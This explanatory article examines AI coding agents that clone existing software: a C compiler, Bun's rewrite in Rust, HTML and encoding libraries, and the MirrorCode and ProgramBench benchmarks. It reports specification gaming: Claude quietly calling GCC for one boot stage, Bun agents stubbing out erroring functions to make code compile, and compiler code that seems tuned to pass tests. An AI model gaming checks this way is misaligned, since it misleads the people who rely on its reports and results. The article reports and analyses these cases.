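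Carlini solved this with GCC. A kernel can combine files compiled by GCC and by the new compiler if both compilers follow the same conventions. The new harness compiled a random majority of the files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its share correctly. If the kernel failed, the harness recompiled some of the new compiler's files with GCC and tested the kernel again, which narrowed down the fault.

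Some invented numbers show why this helps so much. Suppose the kernel has 2,000 files and the new compiler gets 20 of them wrong. A build that uses it for every file will always fail, and the failure doesn't show which files are responsible. If it compiles only 100 random files, there is about a 36% chance that they include none of the bad ones. The kernel then works, which shows that all 100 were compiled correctly. Otherwise the sample probably contains one or two bad files, and repeated halving finds one in about seven builds. An agent with a different sample will probably find a different bug, so 16 agents are useful again. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, so the harness also had to search for such pairs.

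The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000 in model use. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for the x86, ARM and RISC-V processor families. The compiler also compiles several large programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the video tool FFmpeg, and it can compile and run the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

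Carlini is frank about the limitations:

- On x86 machines, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage must fit in 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version came to more than 60, so it calls GCC instead.
- The agents had only begun work on an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Both were still buggy, and the demonstration video used GCC's.
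- The compiler builds many projects but not all, and it can't yet replace a real compiler.
- The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do, even with GCC's optimizations turned off.
- The Rust code is reasonable but well below an expert's standard.

He tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking code that already worked. Late in the project, he had added automatic tests to stop new commits from doing this. The tests enforced the strict rule from the earlier toy example, and here too progress slowed as the product grew. These were the limits of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and models have improved since.

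Carlini writes that Claude "simply cheats" for the 16-bit stage, which is a borderline case of specification gaming. With GCC's help, the compiler passes a test of whether Linux starts, but Carlini had asked for a compiler with no dependencies. He knew about the substitution and reported it, so nobody was misled. A loop with only the startup test would have accepted it.

The experiment also showed that a good test suite can miss major failures. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had built a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

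Critics questioned how independent the agents had been. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes one who pointed out that a human engineer kept redesigning the tests and finding workarounds when all the agents were stuck. Carlini's own account confirms this. He wrote none of the compiler, but he decided what counted as progress and changed the check whenever the agents got stuck.

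Another dispute concerns the phrase "clean-room implementation", which Carlini uses because the agents had no internet access. In software, a clean room normally means that the people writing the new code have never seen the original. Breunig calls the description laughable for a model trained on the contents of GitHub. Cutting off the internet prevents copying during the run but doesn't change what the model learned beforehand, and GCC's source code has been public for decades. In a review, Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, took up the separate question of whether the design was original.

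### Bun's tests outlive its code

The compiler had to match a program written by other people, whereas in May 2026 Jarred Sumner used agents to rewrite his own program, Bun, in Rust. Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Sumner had written it in Zig, a language in which the programmer manages memory by hand, and the team kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these bugs. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

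Tests often call a program's internal functions directly, so they become useless when someone rewrites the program in another language. But Bun's team had written its tests in TypeScript, as programs for Bun to run. The same tests could therefore run on the Rust version, where they served as a conformance suite to check whether it still behaved like the Zig version.

Besides using the tests, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448 files. Two other agents reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. At the peak, 64 agents were working at once.

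The checks got progressively harder. The code first had to compile, and it started with about 16,000 errors. Then the program had to start and run its basic commands before the agents began on the test suite. When the full suite first ran on the project's servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23.

Specification gaming appeared at the first of these checks. Sumner had asked the agents to get the code to compile, and some replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. Others wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later both habits had stopped. His request had poorly expressed what he wanted, but an empty function would have failed the later test suite if any test depended on it.

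The rewrite went into Bun's main codebase on 14 May, after 11 days, once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. The Debian Linux run alone had 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million assertions. Sumner reports that no test was skipped or deleted, and he checked by hand that they were running. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. He watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong, so the rewrite was less autonomous than Cursor's browser project.

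By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all of which the team fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line of Zig both checked a condition and added a file to a list. The Rust translation worked in test builds, but the Rust compiler leaves such checks out of release builds, so in those builds the file was never added to the list. Another fault arose because an agent entered 64 as a placeholder where the original had 2,048, and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Evidently no test needed more than that, although some real projects do.

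The tests could also be too strict. One was meant to check that Bun wouldn't crash on a file with 25,000 nested tables. The Zig version would run out of memory for the task and had to return an error instead of crashing, so the test expected an error. The Rust version used less of that memory and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

Sumner added checks that don't require known correct outputs. A fuzzer feeds a program random input to see whether it crashes, which is a fault under any specification. By July it had run Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files) 100 billion times and prompted about 15 fixes. The other new check was ordinary use. Claude Code had run on the Rust version since 17 June, and he writes that "barely anyone noticed" apart from a faster start on Linux. The first stable release followed on 20 August.

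Bun can also be checked against the tests for Node.js, the older program it is meant to replace. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new release passes 1,517 more of these tests than the last one did. It passes 349 of the 358 tests for working with files, but only 22 of the 110 for Node's debugging interface. The failed tests give Bun's developers a list of remaining work that they didn't have to write themselves. In October the team added a type checker for TypeScript, which *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) describes as a port of an existing checker that passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests.

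### When the suite and the program disagree

A conformance suite can be a more accurate check on an agent's work than the program it came with. JustHTML is a library by Emil Stenström that reads web pages, including the malformed ones that browsers must handle. According to Willison, Stenström connected it almost from the start to html5lib-tests, a public suite of 9,200 tests. *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, Stenström's own account on Friendly Bit, says the library went from passing under 1% of the tests to passing all of them over a couple of months of spare time. When he ran the same suite on other libraries, none reached 90%. The reference implementation, html5lib, scored 88%, so an agent that used it as its reference program would have copied its mistakes.

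Stenström's first parser passed every test but was three times slower than html5lib, which already had a reputation for being slow. None of the tests measured speed. He threw the code away and had the agents start again with a fast Rust parser as a guide. The second version also passed every test, but it was still too slow until an agent could run a benchmark and work on improving the result.

A coverage tool then showed him that the tests never ran large parts of his code. Since he trusted the tests to cover everything important, he told the agent to delete those parts, and one component shrank from 786 lines to 453. He later began to worry and had the agent write a fuzzer, which generates unusual pages to test the parser. The parser had passed every test in a famously thorough suite, but some of these pages still broke it. His account doesn't establish whether the deleted code would have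 prevented those failures. The agent fixed each failure and added a test for it, and the parser then got through 3 million generated pages without a crash.

Once such a suite exists, reusing it takes very little effort. *18th December 2025* (Willison, 2025) lists parsers in JavaScript, OCaml and Swift that people had built with agents against the same tests. In October 2026, Breunig asked Claude to build an emulator of the Nintendo Entertainment System's processor inside a language model. According to Willison, Claude apparently found and used a set of tests for the chip that someone had published 15 years earlier.

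Ladybird, an open-source web browser, is an example of the strictest kind of check against a reference program. In February 2026 its founder, Kling, used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. He gave hundreds of small instructions and made the main decisions himself, so the agents were not working in a loop. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) explains that the new code had to produce the same output as the old, byte for byte. It did so on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript test suite, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own. Kling then browsed the web with both versions running side by side to compare them on every script on the pages he visited. Ladybird made the Rust version the default the same month (Ladybird, 2026).

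To produce identical bytes, the Rust code has to copy incidental details of the C++ code, such as the way it assigns temporary storage. Kling plans to simplify the Rust code once the old version is gone. A computer can check whether the bytes match but not whether pages work, which is all that browser users care about.

A team can also save the reference program for a final check. In *8 posts tagged "vibe-porting"*, Willison describes how the company Reco rebuilt JSONata, a language for querying data, in a different programming language. The existing tests were enough to get a working version in seven hours, for $400 of model use. Reco then ran the old and new versions in parallel for a week to confirm that they behaved alike.

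### Where the right answers came from

In all of these projects, someone had defined correct behavior before the agents started. Carlini had GCC and decades of compiler tests. Bun had its own past behavior, and Stenström had a public standard with thousands of awkward cases already worked out. Even whenwords, whose tests were new, does a version of what many libraries already do, as Breunig says when he introduces it.

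The results were also weakest where the agents had no written answers to check their work against. The C compiler produced slow programs and JustHTML was a slow parser, though both did very well on their test suites. But the lack of written answers can't be the whole explanation. Carlini had set agents to work on speed, and the 16-bit stage failed to meet a precise limit of 32 kilobytes, so some problems were simply hard for the model.

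Breunig considers writing the tests by far the hardest part of starting such a project. He thinks so many developers choose ports and emulators because they can borrow tests for them or take answers from an existing program. His example is Vercel, a web hosting company, which fed a large set of test scripts to a Ralph loop to get a new version of the Bash command line. In his March talk, he repeated a joke that companies will soon give their code away and charge for the tests.

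An agent can also write tests, but it needs a source for the expected results. If GCC is installed, for example, the agent can compile a program with it and record the result. Without a reference program or a standard, the tests can only check the software against the agent's own decisions.

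## What separates a clone from a new design

When Bun moved from Zig to Rust, its code changed throughout, but hardly any users noticed because the program behaved the same. To decide whether an agent has copied a product or designed a new one, it therefore helps to compare its product with the existing one at several levels, including code and behavior.

### Four levels of a program

The first level is purpose, which is what the product is for. The timestamp function lets readers see at a glance how old a comment is. The second level is behavior, which is everything a user can observe, such as the phrase "3 hours ago" and the age at which the function switches from minutes to hours. A library's users are other programmers, so its behavior includes the names of its functions and the form of their results.

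Internal structure is how the program divides up its work. One version of the timestamp function might check a chain of conditions, from seconds up to years, while another looks up the age in a table of limits and phrases. A user couldn't tell which was running. The last level is the code itself, which changes whenever a programmer renames a variable or switches languages.

A change at one level tends to require changes at the levels below it. A function meant to warn moderators about neglected comments would need different phrases, and therefore different code. But a programmer can replace all of the code without changing the other levels, so new code is weak evidence of a new product.

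### From port to new design

A clone is a product made to behave like an existing one, whether or not its code is new. A port is a clone that translates existing source code into another language, as Bun's agents did file by file. A reimplementation reproduces the behavior without translating the code, so its author can structure the new code differently. Carlini's C compiler is meant to be a reimplementation, since it had to be compatible with GCC. In a clean-room reimplementation, the people who write the new code have never seen the original code, though nobody can confirm this from the finished program alone.

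An imitation product serves the same purpose as the original and feels similar to use, but its results need not match exactly. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes ArtCraft, a set of free programs modeled on seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop. The developer Brandon Thomas reportedly built them with help from Claude Opus 5.5. He calls them very early versions and wants to bring them to full parity with Adobe's, according to Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026). If he succeeds, the imitations will have become reimplementations. One of them, PhotoCraft, already has an exact standard to match when it opens Photoshop files, because Adobe publishes a specification of the format.

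A recombination takes parts from several existing products and joins them in a way none of those products did. A new design is a useful product whose purpose, behavior or structure does not come from an existing one. In the table, "free" means the author may choose.

| Kind of product | Purpose | Behavior | Structure | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port | same | same | mostly the same | translation |
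| Reimplementation | same | same | free | new |
| Clean-room reimplementation | same | same | free | new, by writers who never saw the original's |
| Imitation product | same | similar | free | new |
| Recombination | mixed here, | or here, | or here | any |
| New design | new here, | or here, | or here | any |

A program can be a clone in its behavior and a new design in its structure, because a new design needs to be new at only one level. A program that combines parts of existing products is also a new design if it does something useful that none of those products did. A structure borrowed from a rival of the original product is not new, because "existing" covers every earlier product.

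### New to whom, and in what way

Most psychologists who offer a definition require a creative product to be both new and valuable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). Kant had already pointed out that there can be "original nonsense". A file of random instructions would be an example in software. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, Simonton describes the usual two criteria as originality and usefulness, and proposes a third from patent law, that the invention must not be obvious. The philosopher Margaret Boden similarly requires ideas to be new, surprising and valuable in *Creativity in a Nutshell*.

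Not everyone accepts the second requirement. According to the encyclopedia, Alison Hills and Alexander Bird argue that an ingenious device can be creative even if it fails at its job and benefits nobody. They may be right about creativity, but a definition of new software design needs the requirement, because otherwise the unlimited novelty that random changes produce would count as new design.

*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Sussex wanted a circuit that would oscillate. They used a program that made random changes to real circuits and kept the best ones. It produced a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Nobody had thought of solving the problem that way, but the circuit was of little use because it might not work anywhere else. Its behavior depended on accidents,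 including a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in.

Boden also distinguishes two meanings of "new". A P-creative idea (P for psychological) is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. An H-creative idea (H for historical) is also one that nobody has had before. If a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone mending a torn sleeve, Boden would call the remark imaginative, though perhaps not if an adult had just mentioned the key ideas.

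It is usually easier to establish that an idea is new to a person than to a language model, because a person can say whether they have come across it before. A model learned from a large part of the world's public code, its developer rarely publishes a full list of the training data, and the model cannot look it up. An outsider therefore cannot show that a design was new to the model, but can search for an earlier product that had it. For software that agents write, it is more practical to test whether a design is new to history.

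Boden also distinguishes three ways that ideas arise, which are combining, exploring and transforming. Combining joins familiar ideas that nobody had put together, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploring means working within an established style of thinking, which she calls a conceptual space, and finding something that its rules already allowed. She compares this to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was on the map. Transforming changes the rules. Her example is the chemist Kekulé, who proposed that benzene was a ring when chemists thought such molecules were strings.

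In software, finding a better way to order a compiler's optimizations would normally count as exploration. Distributed version-control systems such as Git came closer to transformation, because they no longer required a project to keep its official history on one central server.

Boden's discussion of BACON applies especially well to loops. BACON was a family of programs, begun in the mid-1970s, that rediscovered Ohm's law, Boyle's law and other results from data in scientists' old notebooks. Most of the results were new only to the programs. Boden also discusses the more serious objection that BACON was, in her phrase, "spoon-fed with the relevant questions". Its programmers had told it to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest, whereas the scientists had first needed to ask whether nature followed any mathematical pattern at all.

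A specification gives an agent the same kind of help, because it usually settles the product's purpose and much of its behavior before the agent starts, even if it leaves the structure open. The agent can then be inventive about how the product works without having decided what it should be.

### CURSED, a new language with Go underneath

Huntley's programming language, CURSED, looks like a good counterexample to the idea that agents only copy. In *i ran Claude in a loop for three months*, Huntley says he asked for "a programming language like Golang" (an established language usually called Go) with its keywords swapped for Gen Z slang. His list of 30 entries includes `ready` for `if`, `slay` to begin a function, and `based` and `cringe` for `true` and `false`. He tells agents working on the standard library to think especially hard, because CURSED "is not in your training data set".

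The warning is surely right about the text, since few programs written before 2025 can have begun a function with `slay`. But an agent building CURSED can find answers to most of its design questions in Go. For example, a `bestie` loop should treat an empty list the way Go's `for` loop does. Where CURSED departs from Go, it tends to borrow from something else. Its `periodt` keyword means `while`, which Go lacks but many other languages have.

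Huntley's sample program, which finds the depth of a tree, uses some ordinary programming vocabulary. It contains `struct`, `null` and comments that begin with `//`, where his list has `squad`, `nah` and `fr fr`. Either the compiler accepts both forms or the sample is wrong. In both cases, the old conventions remained in a language meant to replace them.

CURSED is a general-purpose language, which is a familiar kind of product. Its joke also has a precedent in LOLCODE, a 2007 language whose keywords come from captions on cat pictures. CURSED combines Go's rules with a vocabulary from outside programming. That exact combination may never have existed before, but Huntley supplied it in his request, much as the adult in Boden's example supplies the ideas about sleep. The compiler uses the existing LLVM tools to turn programs into executable files.

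The standard library is more likely to contain the agent's own ideas, because Huntley let the agent add anything to it. He calls the packages "really wild and incomplete". Some of them may be new, but they also have to be useful, which is hard for an incomplete package.

CURSED is therefore a recombination, and most of it is a clone of Go. It still shows that an agent can write and extend programs in a notation it has never seen. That ability would help with a new design, though the agent would also have to decide what the notation should mean.

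### The C compiler's familiar architecture

The C compiler is the opposite case, because its purpose and behavior were fixed and its author left most of the internal structure to the agents. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, went through the project's source history to see what the agents had built. The first major commit set out the basic architecture almost all at once, and that architecture was the kind university courses teach.

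A compiler of this kind first translates a program into an intermediate representation, a simplified language in which it can improve the program. Lattner recognized this one at once because it had features called GetElementPtr and Mem2Reg, names from his own LLVM. He was impressed that agents had kept such a large program coherent, and compared it to an early version by a strong team of undergraduates. But he wrote, "I see nothing novel in this implementation," and sharply distinguished implementing known abstractions from inventing new ones.

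Lattner mostly found mistakes where the compiler departed from what a human engineer would build. These departures may have been new, but they made the compiler worse. Several seemed to help it pass the tests at the expense of a general solution.

The design was conventional partly because of the request. Carlini had specified an intermediate representation in SSA form, in which each variable is assigned only once, and a structure that could support several types of processor. GCC and LLVM both fit that description. The agents had those instructions and GCC to match, so they had little reason to look for another architecture. Lattner's review is good evidence that the design was conventional, but much weaker evidence that the model could not have produced a different one.

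According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Berys Gaut argues that nobody can act creatively while following an exact plan that gives both the result and every step towards it. At the start, a creator must be partly ignorant of the end, the means or both. Sumner's guide to translating each Zig pattern into Rust came close to an exact plan. Carlini fixed the end but left many of the means open, which suggests that his agents had room to explore, though they mostly used familiar approaches.

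Lattner also makes the stronger claim that Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust. If that is literally true, parts of the compiler are a port. The evidence he describes is that the compiler's design documents share vocabulary with both systems and show detailed knowledge of them. Close copying could explain this, but so could an engineer who knew both systems well writing the compiler from scratch. A line-by-line comparison of the code would better distinguish the two.

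### When only the inside is new

Dan Blanchard made such a comparison for chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim created the library in 2006, and Blanchard has maintained it for more than a decade. In early March 2026, he released version 7.0.0, a complete rewrite produced with Claude Code. It kept the package name and the functions that other programs call, so developers could switch to it without changing their own code.

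In *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, Willison (2026) reports that Blanchard used JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarism in code, to compare the new release with the previous one. JPlag found at most 1.29% similarity, whereas other releases had mostly scored between 80% and 93%.

Chardet 7 is clearly a clone in its purpose and interface, but it copies the original's answers less exactly. A reader commenting on an article about the release cited its notes, which reported a thirtyfold increase in speed and a rise in accuracy on the project's tests from 88.2% to 98.1%. The higher accuracy means that Chardet 7 must sometimes give a different answer from the original.

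The structure is harder to classify. A low similarity score shows that the code differs from old chardet, but the structure could still come from another encoding detector or a textbook. The score can also miss copying, as Corbet (2026) points out in *The relicensing of chardet*. A translation of chardet into Lisp would score low, although most people would agree that it derived from the original. Blanchard has better evidence in a design document that he drew up with an AI brainstorming tool before the coding began. It described the architecture he wanted, so some of the credit for whatever is new in the structure belongs to him.

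If that structure has no close precedent, chardet 7 is both a clone in its interface and a new design in its structure. The interface matters most to people who use the library, because it keeps their programs working. An engineer who wants to know whether an agent can design would look at the structure, and would need to search for precedents well beyond the old version of chardet.

### Can a trained model work in a clean room?

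Blanchard cited the similarity scores as his defense in a dispute over chardet's license. Chardet had always used the LGPL, which lets anyone use and change the code but requires modified versions to keep the same license. That license had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. Blanchard released the rewrite under the MIT license, which has no such requirement. Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the license, because they had seen plenty of the original code and so the rewrite was not a clean-room implementation.

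In the best-known clean room project, in 1982, Compaq copied the BIOS, the startup software built into IBM's personal computer. One team studied IBM's software and wrote a specification, and a second team built a new version from it. The licensing lawyer Meeker explains in *The Chardet Controversy* that the second team must not have access to the original source code. If its program resembles the original anyway, the company can argue that the resemblance came from the specification.

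Blanchard agreed that he had kept no such separation. He called the method "a means to an end, not the end itself". The end was code that does not derive from the original, and he said his measurements directly established that his code did not. He had started with an empty repository, kept the old source out of it and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code. Willison found one exception in the project's record, where Claude had looked at a file from the old version that lists character sets and their properties.

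A larger problem, as with the C compiler, is that Claude was very likely trained on the original. Corbet adds that anyone can get a low score by asking a model to rewrite code in a different style. He also warns that if a rewrite by a model is enough to remove a license, licenses that require sharing have poor prospects.

Several experts nevertheless sided with Blanchard, at least on the law. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new release to use that license, since nobody had identified any protected material from the old code in it. Meeker thought he was probably right. Willison leaned the same way but found both sides credible. Blanchard later switched to an even more permissive license, 0BSD, but this does not settle Pilgrim's complaint.

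US courts have not settled the training question either. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit in which anonymous programmers accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their public code. The court ruled that the programmers had not given proper notice of their theory about what goes into the models.

Whether the rewrite was lawful is a separate question from whether "clean room" describes it accurately. Lattner's defense of the C compiler addresses a third question, whether it is wrong to learn from earlier work. He finds that criticism ridiculous and points out that he learned from GCC when he built Clang, LLVM's C compiler. That is a fair reply, but someone who had studied GCC's source code would not qualify for the team that writes the new code in a clean-room rewrite of GCC.

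Carlini's offline agents could run GCC, which a clean room allows, but as Breunig objected, they were not ignorant of the source. The encyclopedia describes a related view from the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, who defines originality by how someone arrived at an idea. Newton's calculus was original even though Leibniz also invented it, because Newton did not copy it from him. Nobody can show the same independence for the C compiler, so "offline reimplementation" would be a more accurate name than "clean room".

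A clean room is more plausible when the original's source code has never been public. Photoshop's code is proprietary, so unless some of it leaked, Claude would have learned about the program mainly from manuals, tutorials and the published file format. ArtCraft's developers say they worked from public specifications and from observing the programs, though Guadamuz considers it unknown whether that claim would survive scrutiny. When he asked Claude Opus 5.5 about its abilities, part of its answer was that it can't always tell whether its code resembles something from training. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, but this one is plausible because the model has no copy of its training data to search.

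Agents can also break the separation during a run. Guadamuz distinguishes black-box study of a program, which observes only inputs and outputs, from white-box study, which examines the code. Walled Culture describes a tool called REA that lets an agent inspect a finished application, explain how a feature works and build a version of it for another product. The agent doesn't have the application's source code, but it can examine the compiled program. It then writes the new version itself, so one agent does the work that Compaq divided between two teams.

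### If all design recombines

A skeptic could accept these definitions and still object that clones and new designs differ only in degree, because all design recombines existing ideas. Pilgrim's chardet began as a port of a library from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Clang drew on GCC. In 1979 VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, put the rows and columns of an accountant's ledger on a screen and updated the totals automatically, but ledgers and automatic calculation both already existed. The skeptic could then ask why VisiCalc counts as a new design and CURSED doesn't.

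Boden treats combination as a form of creativity in its own right, and says that most of what great artists and scientists do is exploration. She finds no clear boundary between exploring and transforming, since even a trivial change to the rules allows something that was impossible before. Someone has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental. She prefers to ask how creative an idea is, and in which ways, rather than whether it is creative.

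The objection shows that there is no sharp line between a clone and a new design, but the two still differ. One way to estimate how much is to ask how many questions about the product developers could answer by examining an existing one. For the Bun rewrite, they could answer nearly all of them by checking the old version. They could answer most questions about CURSED by looking at Go, but not which packages belong in the standard library of a joke language. VisiCalc's designers could look at a ledger to see how to arrange rows and columns, but not to learn what should happen to a formula when someone copies it into another row.

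Some questions matter much more than others, so counting them isn't enough. Suppose 195 of the 200 features in a copy of claude.ai match the original. The other five could be new colors and button shapes, or one of them could lead people to use the site for a completely different purpose. Boden's distinction between superficial and fundamental differences requires judgment, which no similarity score can replace.

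## How well agents rebuild existing programs

The C compiler, Bun and chardet were individual projects in which a person guided the agents. They show that agents can clone a substantial program, but not how often agents succeed without guidance. Benchmarks measure this better because they test agents on many programs under the same conditions and count failures as well as successes.

Two benchmarks that appeared in the spring of 2026, MirrorCode and ProgramBench, test whether an agent can rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it can't read. The new program has to behave the same way as the original. The first results seemed to contradict each other. MirrorCode suggested that agents could do weeks of programming on their own, but no agent fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs in ProgramBench.

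### MirrorCode

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built MirrorCode with METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that they announced it in April and released it in July with additional tests. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 programs for agents to rebuild, including Unix utilities, interpreters, compression tools and bioinformatics software. All run from the command line and produce text, so a computer can compare their output exactly.

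The agent gets the program's documentation and a set of example tests. It can run the program on any input but has no internet access. If the target is a calendar utility, the agent might read the manual, print a few months with the original, write a first version and compare the two. It can also score its code on the example tests with a tool that doesn't end the session. Epoch AI holds out the other tests, on average 34% of the total, so that a lookup table built from the example tests will fail. A task counts as solved only if the new program's output matches the original's exactly on every test.

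Scoring takes place in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so an agent can't raise its score by writing code that calls the original. The developers also tested agents that were told to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded under the current setup.

In the result Epoch AI features most prominently, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 6 to 49 times as long at 40 hours a week, though the wide range shows that this estimate is rough.

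The gotree task remains unsolved under MirrorCode's rule because the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, which covered a niche command that edits date annotations. Epoch AI discloses this in a footnote and calls the result near-perfect. Most gotree users would probably agree, unless they rely on that command.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* reports that when MirrorCode launched, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Every model reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, but none rebuilt any of the largest. Failed attempts still typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI says that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since the launch, so these scores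 probably understate what agents can do now.

One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. No model solved any of the largest programs, so this attempt presumably failed too, which suggests that more time alone would not have been enough.

Epoch AI warns against directly comparing the scores in the MirrorCode paper with later ones from its regularly updated leaderboard. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs and tests the other 15 in two languages, generally Go and Ada. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. The paper's experiments covered all 25 programs, with no time limit and a limit of 1 billion tokens on all but the large programs. A model could score lower on the leaderboard than in the paper simply because the easiest programs are missing.

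### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to rebuild 200 programs from open-source projects. The programs range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635, and include small command-line tools, SQLite, FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The agent receives the compiled program and its documentation, and may write its version in any language. It can run the compiled program but can't open the file to analyze it or see any of the tests.

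With 200 programs, the researchers could not write the tests by hand, so they had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 write them. Unlike the agents taking the benchmark, this one could read the source code. It explored each program, collected any suitable tests its developers had written and added its own. A typical test runs the program on an input and checks the text it prints or the files it creates. The agent measured which lines of the source code its tests ran, then wrote more tests for the lines they had missed.

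Some of these tests were too easy to pass. A test that checks only whether a program exits without an error will accept a program that does nothing. The researchers used an automatic filter to flag weak tests, and the agent rewrote them. This reduced the average share of tests that a dummy program passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. The researchers deleted the tests that the dummy could still pass and any that the original program did not pass consistently. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

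In a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests ran 79.7% of the source code on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. On 12 projects with a dedicated suite of end-to-end tests, the generated tests did slightly worse, at 62% against 66%. But a test can run a line without catching a mistake in it. In the earlier timestamp example, the test at 90 seconds ran the rounding line and passed with either rounding rule.

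Yang and colleagues tested nine models and published the results on 6 May 2026. No model passed all the tests for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests for six programs (3% of the tasks), the most of any model. Six of the nine models didn't reach that level for any program. The models mostly did well and badly on the same programs, scoring best on small tools such as fzf, a search utility, and worst on large systems such as FFmpeg and PHP.

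An agent can score zero even when its programs do most of their job, because a program that fails just one of 770 tests is not fully solved. Suppose a program has a 99% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all 770 is 0.99⁷⁷⁰, or about 0.04%. At 99.9% per test, the chance rises to 46%. These figures are only a guide, because real failures come in clusters: one missing feature can cause dozens of tests to fail. But they show that a small improvement in an agent's accuracy can greatly increase the number of programs it fully solves.

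### Why Opus 4.7 scored 56% on one and 0% on the other

Claude Opus 4.7 took both benchmarks, so the gap can't come from a difference between models.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | 66% on average | none |
| Limit on an attempt | at least 1 billion tokens | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| Cost with Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 on average |
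| Tasks Opus 4.7 solved | 56% | 0% |

Program size only partly explains these results. The median program in ProgramBench is about half as long as gotree, so many of the programs Opus 4.7 failed to solve were smaller than gotree, which it rebuilt almost perfectly. Size does help to explain the failures on FFmpeg and PHP, and every model also failed on MirrorCode's largest programs.

The visible tests probably matter more. An agent without tests has to think of everything the original program might do. On many Unix systems, for example, the calendar utility leaves 11 days out of September 1752, when Britain changed calendars. An agent could discover this by printing that month, but it would first have to suspect that the month was unusual. A visible test for September 1752 would show the agent the missing days.

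Yang and colleagues argue that the agent doesn't need to see the tests because it can find out any expected behavior by running the right command. They also checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation. Critics disputed this after finding tests for two undocumented subcommands of seqtk, a tool for biological sequence files. Even when the documentation covers every tested subcommand and option, an agent can miss behavior that it could have discovered.

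Some tasks may also have been impossible to solve completely. When Anthropic ran the benchmark for its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the original program passed less than 90% of the hidden tests on 34 of the 200 tasks. Anthropic attributes this to flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably, and excluded those tasks. Yang and colleagues had already removed the tests that were inconsistent on their own machines, so differences between their machines and Anthropic's may be the cause. An exact copy of any of those 34 programs would have failed Anthropic's version of the benchmark. But this can't explain why nobody solved any of the other 166 tasks.

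The remaining difference is how much the agents did before they stopped. ProgramBench's six-hour limit was much tighter than MirrorCode's budget, but agents submitted their programs voluntarily in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs. Yang and colleagues correctly conclude that the limits did not artificially constrain performance, but the agents may still have stopped before doing all they could. GPT 5.4 submitted after a median of 17 commands, and its runs cost an average of 33 cents. It saw no failing tests, so it had no outside evidence that its copy was incomplete.

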